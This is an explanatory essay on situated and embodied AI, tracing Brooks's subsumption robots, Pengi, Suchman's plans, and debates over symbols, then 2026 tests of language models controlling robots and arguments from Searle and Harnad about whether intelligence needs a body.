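Gat (1998) recalls in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that by the mid-1980s most AI researchers thought a mobile robot should have separate systems for sensing, planning and execution. Such a robot cannot move until all three work. In *A Robust Layered Control System for a Mobile Robot* (1986), Brooks proposed the subsumption architecture, which instead divides the control system into layers. Each layer connects sensors to motors and produces one kind of behaviour. Engineers build and test the lowest layer first, then add others on top without changing it.

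| Layer | What it adds |
|---|---|
| 1 | avoid contact with objects |
| 2 | wander about |
| 3 | explore |
| 4 | build a map and plan routes |
| 5 | notice changes in the surroundings |
| 6 | reason about the world and perform tasks |
| 7 | make and carry out plans that change the world |
| 8 | reason about how objects behave, and adjust plans accordingly |

The layers consist of small modules that run at the same time and send each other short messages. Brooks calls each module "a fairly simple computational machine". A higher layer takes over by suppressing the output of a lower one. The lower layer keeps running, and its output takes effect again when the suppression stops.

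Brooks's first robot, Allen, had the first three layers and a ring of sonar sensors. The lowest layer treats each echo as a push away from the object that caused it, weakening with the square of the distance. A chair one metre ahead pushes four times as hard as a wall two metres behind, so the robot backs away from the chair. A separate module stops the robot if something is directly in front of it. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away.

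The wandering layer chooses a random direction about every ten seconds and adds it to the pushes from the echoes. The sum replaces the lowest layer's steering command. The exploring layer picks a distant place, suppresses the random direction and substitutes the direction towards that place. The lower layers may steer the robot round a wastepaper basket on the way, so the exploring layer measures how far the wheels have actually taken the robot and corrects the course.

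Herbert, a later robot, collected empty drink cans from the desks at MIT. Its modules hardly communicated with each other. Once the driving module had brought the robot up to a can, the arm's module detected that the wheels had stopped and began to reach, without a signal from the driving module. The hand closed whenever something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers, so it would also take a can that somebody held out to it. Herbert stored hardly anything for longer than about three seconds. It picked up cans more than a hundred times in tests, but it found a can, grasped it and brought it back in a single run only in a final demonstration.

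Brooks (1991) generalised from such robots in *Intelligence Without Representation*. He thought AI researchers had designed tidy formal models of the world and assumed that the senses could fill them in. His robots worked in ordinary offices without a central model, because each activity connected directly to the world through perception and action. The website A History of AI quotes his slogan, "The world is its own best model", and his reason, that the world is always up to date and contains every detail. A robot that senses often enough needs no stored description, so it has nothing to correct when somebody moves a chair. Most of the frame problem also disappears, because the robot has few stored statements to update.

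The argument works best for things the robot can sense now. The world contains every detail of the next room, but a robot in the corridor has to go there to sense them. And if a robot runs towards every can-shaped object, its designer has already decided what is relevant. For this reason Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher sympathetic to Brooks, said that the robots "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". *Intelligence without Representation*, a later history of Brooks's paper of the same name, reports that he complained of being read as rejecting all representation. He rejected a central, objective description of the world. His own list of layers includes maps and plans, though Allen never had those layers.

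A program can use the world as its own model without a robot body, although Brooks insists on robots. *Intelligence without Robots*, Oren Etzioni's reply to Brooks, proposes operating systems and databases as real environments for intelligent programs. A program that lists the files in a folder before deleting one, instead of relying on an old list, is using the world as its own model.

### The bee that is chasing me

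Philip Agre and David Chapman, then at MIT, tested a similar idea in the video game Pengo, where the player controls a penguin chased by bees through a maze of ice blocks. The penguin can crush a bee by kicking a block into it. A planner like STRIPS would need a statement of the position of every block and bee, and the bees' movements would soon make its plan out of date. *Pengi* describes a program that plays the game without an explicit model of the world. Agre and Chapman argue that improvisation is central to real life because life is complex and urgent, even though people do make plans.

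Pengi's representations describe things by their relation to the player and to what the player is doing. Agre and Chapman called them deictic, from the Greek for "pointing". *Situated Activity*, a set of course notes from Hampshire College, compares them with the usual kind of representation.

| Usual representation | Deictic representation |
|---|---|
| block 213 is at position 427, 991 | the block I'm pushing |
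| block 213 is next to bee 23 | the bee on the other side of this block next to me |

Suppose the rule is to run away from "the bee that is chasing me". A program that numbers the bees has to check which one fits the rule, and check again when the situation changes. With a deictic representation, the program's visual routines mark whichever bee is chasing the penguin, and the rule applies to that bee. If another bee takes over the chase, the phrase then refers to the new one, and the program has no database to update. The network that chose Pengi's actions had no memory. Long sequences that looked planned, such as running away, hitting a wall and kicking through it, came from applying simple rules to a changing situation.

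Pengi played badly, by its designers' own account, and its visual routines worked on the game's data rather than on a camera image. A deictic phrase also does not track a particular individual. If two bees look alike and one leaves the screen and comes back, "the bee that is chasing me" cannot be used to record which one it was.

Matthew Ginsberg objected to a related kind of system that stores the right action for every possible situation. With 20 yes-or-no facts there are about a million situations, and with 100 there are about 10^30, far too many to store. Chapman, in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, answered that Pengi's design escapes this objection because one rule about "the block I'm pushing" covers every block in every position, so the system doesn't list situations. He supported this with a program of the same design that stacked blocks to spell a word, a task Ginsberg had given as an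 example of one too hard for such systems. The answer is convincing for tasks where the next step is visible in the scene, as it is with a half-spelled word.

### Plans at the photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, studied how people use plans. Xerox's copiers had many functions, but customers could work only three or four of them, which made it hard to sell the machines on the others. Longer instructions overwhelmed people. According to *On rereading* (Duguid, 2013), someone reportedly suggested a second set of instructions to explain the first. Instead, Xerox built a help system that was supposed to recognise the user's goal and guide them through it step by step.

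The You On AI Encyclopedia's *Plans and Situated Actions* describes how Suchman filmed pairs of people trying to make double-sided copies with the help of this system. Working in pairs made them talk about what they were doing. She transcribed the films in separate columns for what the users said and did, the few actions the machine could detect, what the machine displayed, and why its designers had made it do so. The machine could register a button press or an open cover, but not a puzzled look or a question to a partner. As a result, some users thought they had made a mistake when they hadn't, and others made one but carried on because the next instruction still seemed to fit.

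Suchman (1985), in *Plans and Situated Actions*, concluded that plans are a resource for action and do not determine it. In an interview quoted in Women of IxD's *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*, she says people certainly make plans, but a plan "doesn't literally get you from here to there". Her best-known example is a canoeist who studies some rapids and plans a route between the rocks. Once in the water, the canoeist relies on skill and responds to the river, and the plan has served its purpose if it put the canoe in a good position to start. Suchman thinks plans are vague with good reason, because nobody can foresee the circumstances in which they will carry them out.

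*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988) drew on this kind of sociology to distinguish plans as programs, whose steps are executed, from plans as communication, which are used like directions from a friend. "Turn left after the church" is useful only to someone who can recognise a church and work out what to do if the road is closed.

Suchman's films are good evidence that this help system failed because it had so little information about its users, but weaker evidence for her general claim that any machine that works from advance descriptions of a situation will have the same trouble. She did not compare the copier with one that had more sensors, and a camera and a microphone would have picked up much of what went into her first column. Even Shakey used its plans partly as a resource, since PLANEX chose each step by checking which part of the plan suited the present state of the model.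 But PLANEX relied only on the model, so any change that Shakey's sensors had missed could not affect the choice.

### Absent and abstract things

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in 1991. By his account, Brooks thought that about 97% of behaviour needs no representation, and that nobody would understand the rest without first explaining that part. Kirsh accepted that robots could do more without concepts than most people had supposed, but he denied that the method would extend to everything. He listed activities in which the present scene doesn't determine the right action, such as taking precautions against a danger that hasn't appeared yet, predicting what another person will do, following a new recipe, or working out how many sheets of paper a parcel needs before unrolling any. Kirsh argued that a creature needs concepts for these activities, because concepts let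 it think about things that are absent or have no particular location.

Agre and Chapman had already proposed, in a passage that Meaningness reproduces, that abstract reasoning appears late in human development because it depends on concrete activity. But they didn't provide a mechanism, and asked how this could work even in principle. Their proposal is therefore a research programme and doesn't refute Kirsh, who could accept that children learn to grasp objects before they learn to count.

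A more practical answer is to arrange the surroundings so that absent things matter less. In *Lifeworld Analysis*, Agre and Horswill study the conventions by which people keep their environment in order, and how these simplify the computation an activity requires. A cook who always puts clean forks in the rack and dirty ones in the sink doesn't have to remember the history of each fork. The cook has less to remember, but still has to remember where the rack is and what it is for.

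Work in Brooks's own laboratory also partly supported Kirsh. Maja Matarić's robot Toto, from about 1990, followed walls and corridors and recorded them as landmarks. It could then return to a landmark that was out of sight, which Grey Walter's tortoises could never do. Each landmark had its own small module, which passed signals to its neighbours to indicate the way, whereas Shakey's map was a central list of statements. Kirsh was right that something inside the robot had to stand for a place it could not sense, but this record could be built from the same kind of parts as the layers that avoid obstacles.

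### Whether these systems use symbols

Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, made a more sweeping objection. Herbert Simon had helped to found AI in the 1950s and, with Allen Newell, had proposed that intelligence consists in processing symbols. Vera and Simon contested the claims that this approach cannot explain fast interaction with a changing environment, and that planning and representation are irrelevant to everyday activity. They defined a symbol as a pattern that stands for something, and a symbol system as one that takes in patterns from the senses, transforms them and sends out others that move the limbs. On that definition, Pengi is a symbol system, because it has a signal that stands for the bee chasing the penguin. The signal stands for different bees at different times, but it is still a symbol, just as the word "today" is a symbol even though the day it refers to changes.

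Clancey (1993) responded to Vera and Simon's *Situated Action* in an article with the same main title, accusing them of a category error. He denies that processes in the brain are similar in kind to symbols such as words and maps, which people create and other people read. If a researcher describes a person's behaviour in symbols, it doesn't follow that the description is stored in the person's head. In *Situated cognition*, the philosopher Peter Slezak agrees that Vera and Simon rebut many of their opponents' claims, but thinks they overlook a reading on which those opponents may have a revolutionary insight.

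Vera and Simon have the better case about programs, because anyone can open Pengi's code and find the signal that stands for the bee. But their definition of a symbol is very wide, like the definition of representation by which the arms of Watt's governor represent an engine's speed. If every useful signal is a symbol, calling both Pengi and STRIPS symbol systems leaves out the difference Agre and Chapman cared about, which is that Pengi doesn't need a name for every block, as STRIPS does. Clancey's point stands for brains. Whether neurons work with anything like statements in logic is a question for neuroscience, and a program that plays Pengo can't settle it.

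### Where the information is kept

None of these systems needed a new kind of computation. Shakey's programs ran on a PDP-10, a standard machine of its time. Allen's layers ran on a computer beside the robot, Herbert carried 24 small processors, and Pengi was itself a program. In the perception-action loop, the function f maps sensor readings to actions. Shakey's f condensed the readings into a model and planned from it, whereas Allen's lowest layer used little more than the latest echoes. A Turing machine can compute either function. The dispute was about whether to keep information in the machine or in its surroundings, and when to consult it.

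Whether a robot should act from a stored model or look again depends partly on how long looking takes. According to Nilsson, Shakey's camera needed about ten seconds to start up before it could take a picture. Suppose that acting on an outdated fact wastes five minutes. Looking first then saves time on average only if the chance that the fact has changed is more than 10 in 300, or 1 in 30. For a sensor that responds in a tenth of a second, the threshold falls to 1 in 3,000. Brooks's advice to keep looking was therefore good for a robot with fast sensors in a busy office, but less good for Shakey, whose boxes mostly stayed where they were.

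By the 1990s many engineers were combining the two methods. Their robots had a fast layer that reacted to sensor readings, a slow layer that planned, and a middle layer that switched reactions on and off to suit the plan. Stanley, the driverless car that won a 2005 desert race run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had about 30 modules in six layers. Wooldridge, Parsons and colleagues (2016) describe it in their lecture slides as a mixture of subsumption and deliberate planning.

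Current robots often learn both parts. A vision-language-action model is a neural network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. In some designs, a large network interprets the scene and the instruction a few times a second, while a smaller one turns the latest sensor readings into motor commands much more often. Such a robot keeps looking at the can as it reaches, as Herbert did, but it also relies on stored information, as Shakey did, because training has left it with general expectations about cans, desks and hands. Many of these models take only the last few images as input, so a robot using one needs a separate memory to go back for a can it saw ten minutes ago in another room.

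## Why moving proved harder than calculating, and whether it still does

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's perception and mobility. Roboticists call this Moravec's paradox, though it is a paradox only if one expects the same tasks to be hard for machines and people.

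The evidence available in 1988 supported him. Programs had been proving elementary theorems for about thirty years, while Shakey had needed hours to carry out a plan in rooms with specially chosen floor tiles. The contrast is still easy to find. In September 2026 AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, and two months later, in a simulated test, no language model got any laundry into a washing machine. But in the same test every model walked a humanoid robot to its goal every time, which most one-year-olds could not do.

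### Evolution, data, hands and the choice of tasks

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving animals' senses and movements for hundreds of millions of years, and the results occupy large parts of the brain that work without our noticing. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so people do it slowly and with effort. On this account, seeing feels simple only because we don't notice how much processing it takes, and an engineer who wants a robot to see has to reproduce that processing.

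That account convincingly explains why people misjudge the difficulty, but it predicts less well what will be hard for machines. Vision is far older than language, and language is far older than mathematics, so by that account machines should have mastered mathematics first and vision last. Chess fits the prediction, since a computer beat the world champion in 1997. But neural networks became the dominant way to label photographs from 2012, GPT-3 wrote fluent English in 2020, and research-level mathematics came later still. Walking is also very old, yet a machine with no computer can walk down a ramp.

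The supply of data fits that order better. By the 2010s the web held vast amounts of text and photographs. In chess and mathematics, a program can generate its own practice material because it can check whether a game is won or a proof is valid. Movement has no such supply. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, calls the field "science rich and data poor". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Investors have put nearly $12 billion into humanoid robots this year*, cites the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg on a "100,000-year data gap", the time a person would need to read all the text used to train large language models. People in warehouses in China and the United States are paid to produce robot data, and eight hours of tedious work yields eight hours of data. If Goldberg's years are years of nonstop reading, 10,000 people recording eight hours every day would need 30 years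 to match them.

An hour of reading and an hour of movement don't contain the same amount of information, and nobody knows how many hours a robot needs. Children learn to use their hands in a few years. Goldberg's gap therefore measures how much more data robots would need to repeat what worked for language, but other ways of making a robot dexterous may need less. Some people who stress the shortage also profit from it. Dexory, whose founders told Lichtenberg that the industry lacks data, sells the data its warehouse robots collect.

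Another possible reason is that robots have had poor hands and sensors. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks notes that the most common robot hand is still two parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Many laboratories have built hands with jointed fingers, but none has been strong and durable enough for industrial use.

Letting a person operate a robot remotely partly separates the effect of its hands from the effect of data. If the operator can fold a towel with the robot's grippers, the grippers are good enough for towels, and an automatic controller that fails must lack something else. Operators do fold towels and T-shirts this way, and neural networks have learned to copy them. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who explains that such tasks work because a simple pinch is enough, the operator can see whether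 the cloth is in the grip, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. Holson has also listed fifteen tasks that any eight-year-old can do, such as cleaning peanut butter off one's own hand. Operators would struggle to demonstrate these because they can't feel what the robot touches and can do little with its fingers beyond opening and closing them. So robots mainly lack data for folding towels, but their hands are also a problem when the task is cleaning off peanut butter.

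The paradox may also come from the tasks researchers choose to discuss. Suppose there are a hundred tasks, half of them hard for people and half hard for machines, with no connection between the two. On average, 25 will be easy for both and 25 hard for both. Few people study tasks that both can already do, or tasks that look hopeless. In the 50 that remain, whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, and vice versa. Selection alone would then produce what looks like a general law. This is a good reason to distrust the paradox as a law, but it doesn't explain why a particular task stays hard. Neglect doesn't explain why robots are bad at laundry, since researchers have been trying to get robot arms to handle objects for more than 65 years, and venture capital for humanoid robots reached nearly $12 billion in the first eleven months of 2026.

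### Brooks on touch

Tesla and Figure, two companies that build humanoid robots, intend to teach them manual skills mainly from video of people at work. The people who record for Tesla wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts or pick things up. Brooks argues that this plan will fail because the recordings leave out touch.

Two films from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden show a woman lighting a match. In the first, she takes it from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes four times as long. A hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation, which conveys shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles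 detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip, so that a person can tighten their grip before dropping it. Ruffini endings register the stretching of the skin, and other sensors in the muscles and tendons register length and force. A video records where the fingers went but none of this sensory information.

The plan drew support from neural networks that had learned to transcribe speech, label images and write text from very large collections of examples. Brooks also says that all three successes relied on technologies people had already developed to send sounds, sights and words to people in other places or times. Telephone engineers had worked out which parts of a voice signal a listener needs, and speech systems use that knowledge when they cut sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and separate each slice into bands of pitch. Cameras and screens did something similar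 for pictures, and writing did it for language. Nobody has developed a comparable way to record touch and play it back to another person.

Brooks says that engineers had to build knowledge of human senses into the early stages of each system. His example for images is the convolutional network, which treats a cat in the corner of a picture the same way as one in the middle. Later networks drop much of that built-in structure and learn it from more pictures, so it may be more convenient than necessary. His stronger claim is that recordings of touch hardly exist, and more computing power can't replace missing recordings. Researchers at MIT have started to make such recordings. An operator wears a glove with a robot hand fixed rigidly about ten centimetres from their own. The robot hand copies the operator's finger movements, and its sensors record what it touches.

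The match films support Brooks less clearly. The woman had used sensitive fingertips all her life and had no chance to practise without them. Readers of the essay raised similar objections, and one mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that the clerk's dexterity is very different from other people's, and that nobody without touch can reach into a bag and pick out the right object unseen. That is a good reply for tasks where the hand is out of sight. But he also told a reader that he was not arguing about speed, only that current approaches won't learn the tasks at all, and the woman with numb fingertips did eventually light her match. She could still feel the rest of her hand, so the films don't show what a person could do with vision alone.

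Brooks's claims imply two results that would prove him wrong, though he doesn't name any himself. He forecasts that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away, so such a deployment before September 2035 would refute the forecast. It would not refute his argument about touch if the robots had touch sensors and had learned from touch data. A robot trained only on ordinary video would refute that argument if it could do a wide range of jobs where the camera can't see the important contact, such as threading a nut behind a panel. Brooks has a stake in the question, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why he doesn't build humanoids.

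### From a picture and a sentence to a movement

The robots that Brooks criticises mostly run on some kind of vision-language-action model. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, describes how Google researchers developed this design. Their 2022 system, SayCan, used a language model to break "clean up the spill" into steps such as getting a rag, and other software turned each step into movement. The next year they took a language model that could already interpret images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations, producing RT-2, the first vision-language-action model.

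A language model outputs fragments of text from a fixed list, so the researchers had to express movements in the same form. They divided the range of each movement into 256 equal intervals, numbered from 0 to 255. If the gripper can move up to 5 cm left or right in one command, and 0 is the far left, each interval is about 0.04 cm wide and 179 means about 2 cm to the right. Similar numbers give the movement forwards and up, three rotations, and how far to open the gripper. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the human operator's numbers more probable for each image and instruction. In use, the robot makes the movement, takes a new picture and runs the network again. This is the perception-action loop with a neural network as f.

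Because of the earlier training on text and pictures, much less robot data is needed. In one Google demonstration, RT-2 picks up a banana and moves it to the number 3. The network has to learn how to grasp and carry from robot data, but it already has some connection between the word "banana" and what a banana looks like, and between the number 3 and the shape of the digit.

Copying people has a known weakness. If the gripper drifts slightly off the path an operator would have taken, the next image differs a little from anything in the demonstrations, so the next command is likely to be worse. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, describes a remedy in which people supply the right action for the situations the robot ends up in. Speed was another problem. The largest version of RT-2 needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second,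 far too few for many tasks. One solution is to pair a slow network with a fast one. In Figure's Helix, which *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026) cites, the fast network issues commands 200 times a second.

### Language models at the controls

In the past year researchers have also tried using general language models to control robots without first adapting the models to them. In *Embodied GPT-5.1*, Spinelli and Martins (2026) connected OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to a small robot with two driven wheels and a camera at the University of São Paulo. The model had to find and touch a toy penguin. At each step it received a new picture along with all the earlier pictures and its own notes. It could reply only with a command to go forward for some number of seconds, reverse, or turn by some angle.

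GPT-5.1 succeeded in four of five trials, and in the fifth the robot got stuck against a table leg that it had no touch sensor to detect. In five trials of a harder task, knocking the toy penguin over, the model succeeded twice, partly succeeded once and failed twice. In one run the robot drove forward until the penguin, which had been left of centre, disappeared from view. The model wrote in its notes that the penguin must now be off to the left, and turned the robot that way. Later in the same run it lost sight of the penguin again and went after a different one in the distance. It also spiralled inefficiently towards its target because it kept driving forward before it had turned far enough.

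OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, can control an arm much more precisely. *VICTR* (2026) describes one way it can control a two-armed robot. Astra first writes a program that sends target positions to the arms 30 times a second and stops them if something goes wrong. It then looks at pictures from three cameras, plans one to three seconds of movement, waits while the program carries it out, and looks again.

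The results depend heavily on the task. The start-up Robocurve tested Astra on a real arm, and Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) reports that Astra put a red block into a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts but fitted a round puzzle piece into its slot in only 2 of 20. A block can land anywhere in the bowl, but a puzzle piece a millimetre out of place catches on the edge. A person would feel it catch and nudge it. One would expect this difference from Brooks's argument, but the results don't show that a lack of touch caused the failures, since better vision or finer positioning might also have seated the piece.

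The Chinese robot maker Galbot found a similar pattern in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026). Astra reached 92% success at following directions through buildings, but struggled to coordinate a robot hand's fingers to turn an object. Thirty seconds of walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about two and three-quarter hours in total. The simulator froze the physics while Astra worked, but a real humanoid in mid-step would have fallen before the first answer arrived. With a separate controller to handle the whole body, Astra beat the comparison methods on 13 of 30 humanoid tasks.

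The way engineers connect a model to a robot also affects the scores. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested several language models with a range of robot bodies and controls, from direct motor commands to more abstract instructions. *JustRUA* (2026) cites the study as showing that performance depends strongly on the choice of controls. Wallstreetcn's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports a simulated contest, RoboColiseum, in which the researchers removed parts of the system. Without a record of its previous actions, Astra put a block into a box in two of four layouts instead of all four. In both failures, it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same unsuccessful movement.

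### A simulated humanoid with chores to do

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, reports the broadest test so far of language models on a humanoid body. The test has ten tasks for a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each task, a model gets five practice episodes, each in a new scene. It keeps only the notes and code it wrote, then attempts ten more scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A full success scores 100, and partial progress earns part of that.

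| Model | Score | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

The results behind the average varied widely by task. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart delivered by a conveyor. Those three tasks and walking, at which no model failed, account for 40 of its 61 successes. All the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts, and none put any laundry in the machine.

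The difference lies in the objects and the space around them rather than in thinking versus moving, since fitting a part onto a cart takes little thought. Piano keys, abacus beads and machine parts are rigid and stay where one expects them, but clothes change shape whenever the hand moves, and a plate has to go into a narrow space between other things. The models could also save working code from their practice, which helps most when the next piano is much like the last. Moravec's comparison with a small child groups all these skills together, but by late 2026 machines were better at some of them than at others.

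A robot can also succeed in simulation because the simulated task is easier than the real one. Friction, the bending of cloth and the give of a rubber fingertip are hard to calculate, so simulated contact is least reliable where robots have most trouble. NVIDIA, which runs its own simulated benchmark, reports that its rankings correlate strongly with those from a test on real robots. That helps in deciding which of two controllers is better, but a controller that succeeds 60% of the time in simulation may not do so in a kitchen. Robocurve, a start-up, warns in a statement carried by its investor Y Combinator that models which look strong in simulation can do much worse on real machines. Robocurve has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells tests on real machines, but the block and puzzle piece in its own tests were physical objects.

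### Playground's index

Playground, a company that evaluates robot controllers for their makers, combines results from many benchmarks into one rating. If R is the difference between two ratings, the odds that the higher-rated controller outscores the other on the same benchmark are

10^(R/400) to 1

A lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, and a lead of 800 points means 100 to 1. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra about 800 points above π0, a vision-language-action model that led the index in October 2024. General language models now hold the top two places, ahead of every controller designed for robots.

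These odds compare controllers with each other, and a controller can easily beat its rivals while failing most of the time. On real robots, the best language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in a benchmark called RoboDojo-RC. Playground reports that each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs about $115. Since about nine in ten attempts fail, a single attempt must take about three minutes and cost about $11.50. Playground also projects that, if progress continues at its pace since September, the best model will complete nine in ten of these tasks within a year, at about three minutes and $12 each. Because each attempt would take about as long as it does now, the projected savings come entirely from fewer failures.

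The projection assumes that the leader's odds against π0 will keep doubling every five weeks, after two years in which they doubled about every five months. Three months of data is weak support for that assumption. The odds grew about ninefold over those months, including a roughly fivefold increase in eight days, when Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 points. At the slower pace, the same model would complete about a quarter of the hardest tasks in a year's time. Still, the recent gains span more than one kind of task. On the five benchmarks Playground has followed longest, the best controller now succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier.

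Dedicated controllers are still better at some tasks. In RoboColiseum, four general models beat them at following instructions and judging space but did worse than a dedicated controller at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. *VICTR* likewise concludes that Astra already reasons and plans well, but that controllers trained for the robot are still better at physical execution. Both tests either predate Playground's two leaders or used the earlier Astra. None of these systems has yet been shown to work unattended for long, and *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* found no evidence in the literature of robots doing so across a broad range of tasks.

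### Skill without a history of moving

Spinelli and Martins think their penguin experiment challenges the view that such abilities can develop only in something with a body. By their account, GPT-5.1 had learned from text and images, with no training in real or simulated surroundings, yet it worked out where an object must be after the robot had moved past it. They tested only one model, in a handful of trials, and didn't compare it with a simpler program, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well GPT-5.1 can do this. But a few clear cases are enough to counter the claim that a system without bodily experience couldn't do it at all.

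The later models perform far better, but it is less clear what they learned from. Vedder writes that OpenAI trained Astra on first-person video and on recordings of remotely operated robots. Playground suspects that laboratories have been adjusting their newest models for robots. Across 21 language models, skill at controlling robots mostly rises with skill at writing code, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict. Playground says its results can't identify the cause. The clearest evidence for learning without a body therefore comes from the earlier, less skilful model, because the most skilful models may have learned partly from recorded movement.

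Even then, the movements in the recordings were not the model's own. Astra could put a block in a bowl with an arm it had never used, and anyone who holds that skill must grow out of one's own bodily experience has to explain how. The result is compatible with a weaker claim, that the training data must include somebody's bodily experience, since people with bodies wrote the text and took the pictures. How well a robot does chores can't settle whether intelligence as such needs a body.

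Speed and fine contact are still unsolved, and they will probably need different remedies. Under the simple rule for correcting a hand's position, a delay of 40 seconds would limit k, the strength of the correction, to about 0.04 per second, so a hand 1 cm from its target could move back at only about 0.4 mm per second. Faster chips and smaller models can shorten that delay, and a fast low-level controller can handle movements that cannot wait for the model. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (2026) has begun to test whether GPT-6 can interpret touch as well as images, but making the model faster does not provide touch data if the fingertips have no sensors. If robots with sensitive hands learn to load the washing machine and those with only cameras do not, Brooks will have been right about touch, however soon it happens.

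## Whether general intelligence requires a body

Sensitive fingertips may be necessary for loading a washing machine without being necessary for intelligence. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists make a stronger claim, that a machine without a body cannot be generally intelligent at all. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain of tasks, given enough time and information. With that definition, the case for a body can be written as one argument:

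1. General intelligence requires internal states that are about things in the world.
2. A system's states can be about the world only if the system has causal contact with it.
3. That contact requires a body that senses and moves.
4. So a machine without a body cannot be generally intelligent, let alone superintelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject at least one premise. Much depends on what counts as contact. A thermometer touches the air it measures, but a historian's contact with Julius Caesar is a long causal chain through witnesses, scribes and printers.

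### The man in the room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against the idea that running the right program is enough to have a mind. His main example was a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't include this detail.

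Searle imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. He has rules in English for matching the symbols by their shapes and passing other symbols out in return. The people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he passes out answers. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running a program with the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand the story either.

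Some researchers at Yale answered Searle with the "robot reply", that the computer would understand if it were inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. Searle first points out that they concede thinking is more than manipulating symbols, since they add causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the Chinese symbols come from the camera and some of those he passes out move the robot's legs. He knows neither fact and follows the rules as before, so he concludes that the camera and the legs add no understanding.

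If Searle's argument works, it counts against a robot controlled by a program as much as against a computer on a desk, so it doesn't support the view that a machine needs a body. He thinks a machine would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and he considers it an empirical question whether other materials could have them.

Searle's argument infers that the whole system doesn't understand because the man inside it doesn't, and this step is weak. Researchers at Berkeley had objected that the man is only one part of a system that does understand. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he would still understand nothing. But the robot's camera and legs would remain outside him even if he memorised the rules. People can see even though no single nerve cell knows that its signals come from an eye. The man's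 ignorance is therefore poor evidence that the robot doesn't understand, though this doesn't prove that it does.

For general intelligence in Bakshi's sense, it matters more that Searle assumes nobody outside the Chinese room can tell its answers from a native speaker's. In Searle's view, a machine could therefore outdo every human at acquiring and using skills and still understand nothing.

### Harnad's dictionary and five kinds of grounding

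In 1990 the psychologist Stevan Harnad described a related difficulty, the symbol grounding problem. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where each entry leads only to more characters. *Representation in Dynamical Systems* (2021) quotes his question of how the meanings of symbols could be grounded in "anything but other meaningless symbols". The shapes of words don't help, because few words resemble what they stand for. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad remarks that if they did, there would be no grounding problem, but probably no natural language either.

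Harnad's solution was to connect some symbols to the senses. An "iconic" representation preserves the pattern that an object projects onto a sensory surface, and a "categorical" one keeps only the features that distinguish kinds of object. Other words can then get their meaning from the symbols connected in this way. For example, someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn what a zebra is from a description.

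In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same question about language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of the symbols older programs used. They distinguish five things that researchers call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and a thing in the world | "Paris" and the city |
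| Sensorimotor | a concept and sensory or motor representations | "football" and the movement of kicking |
| Relational | a word and other words | "bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | what two speakers take a remark to mean | asking someone to rephrase an unclear sentence |
| Epistemic | a word and a store of facts | a symptom and the rules in a medical database |

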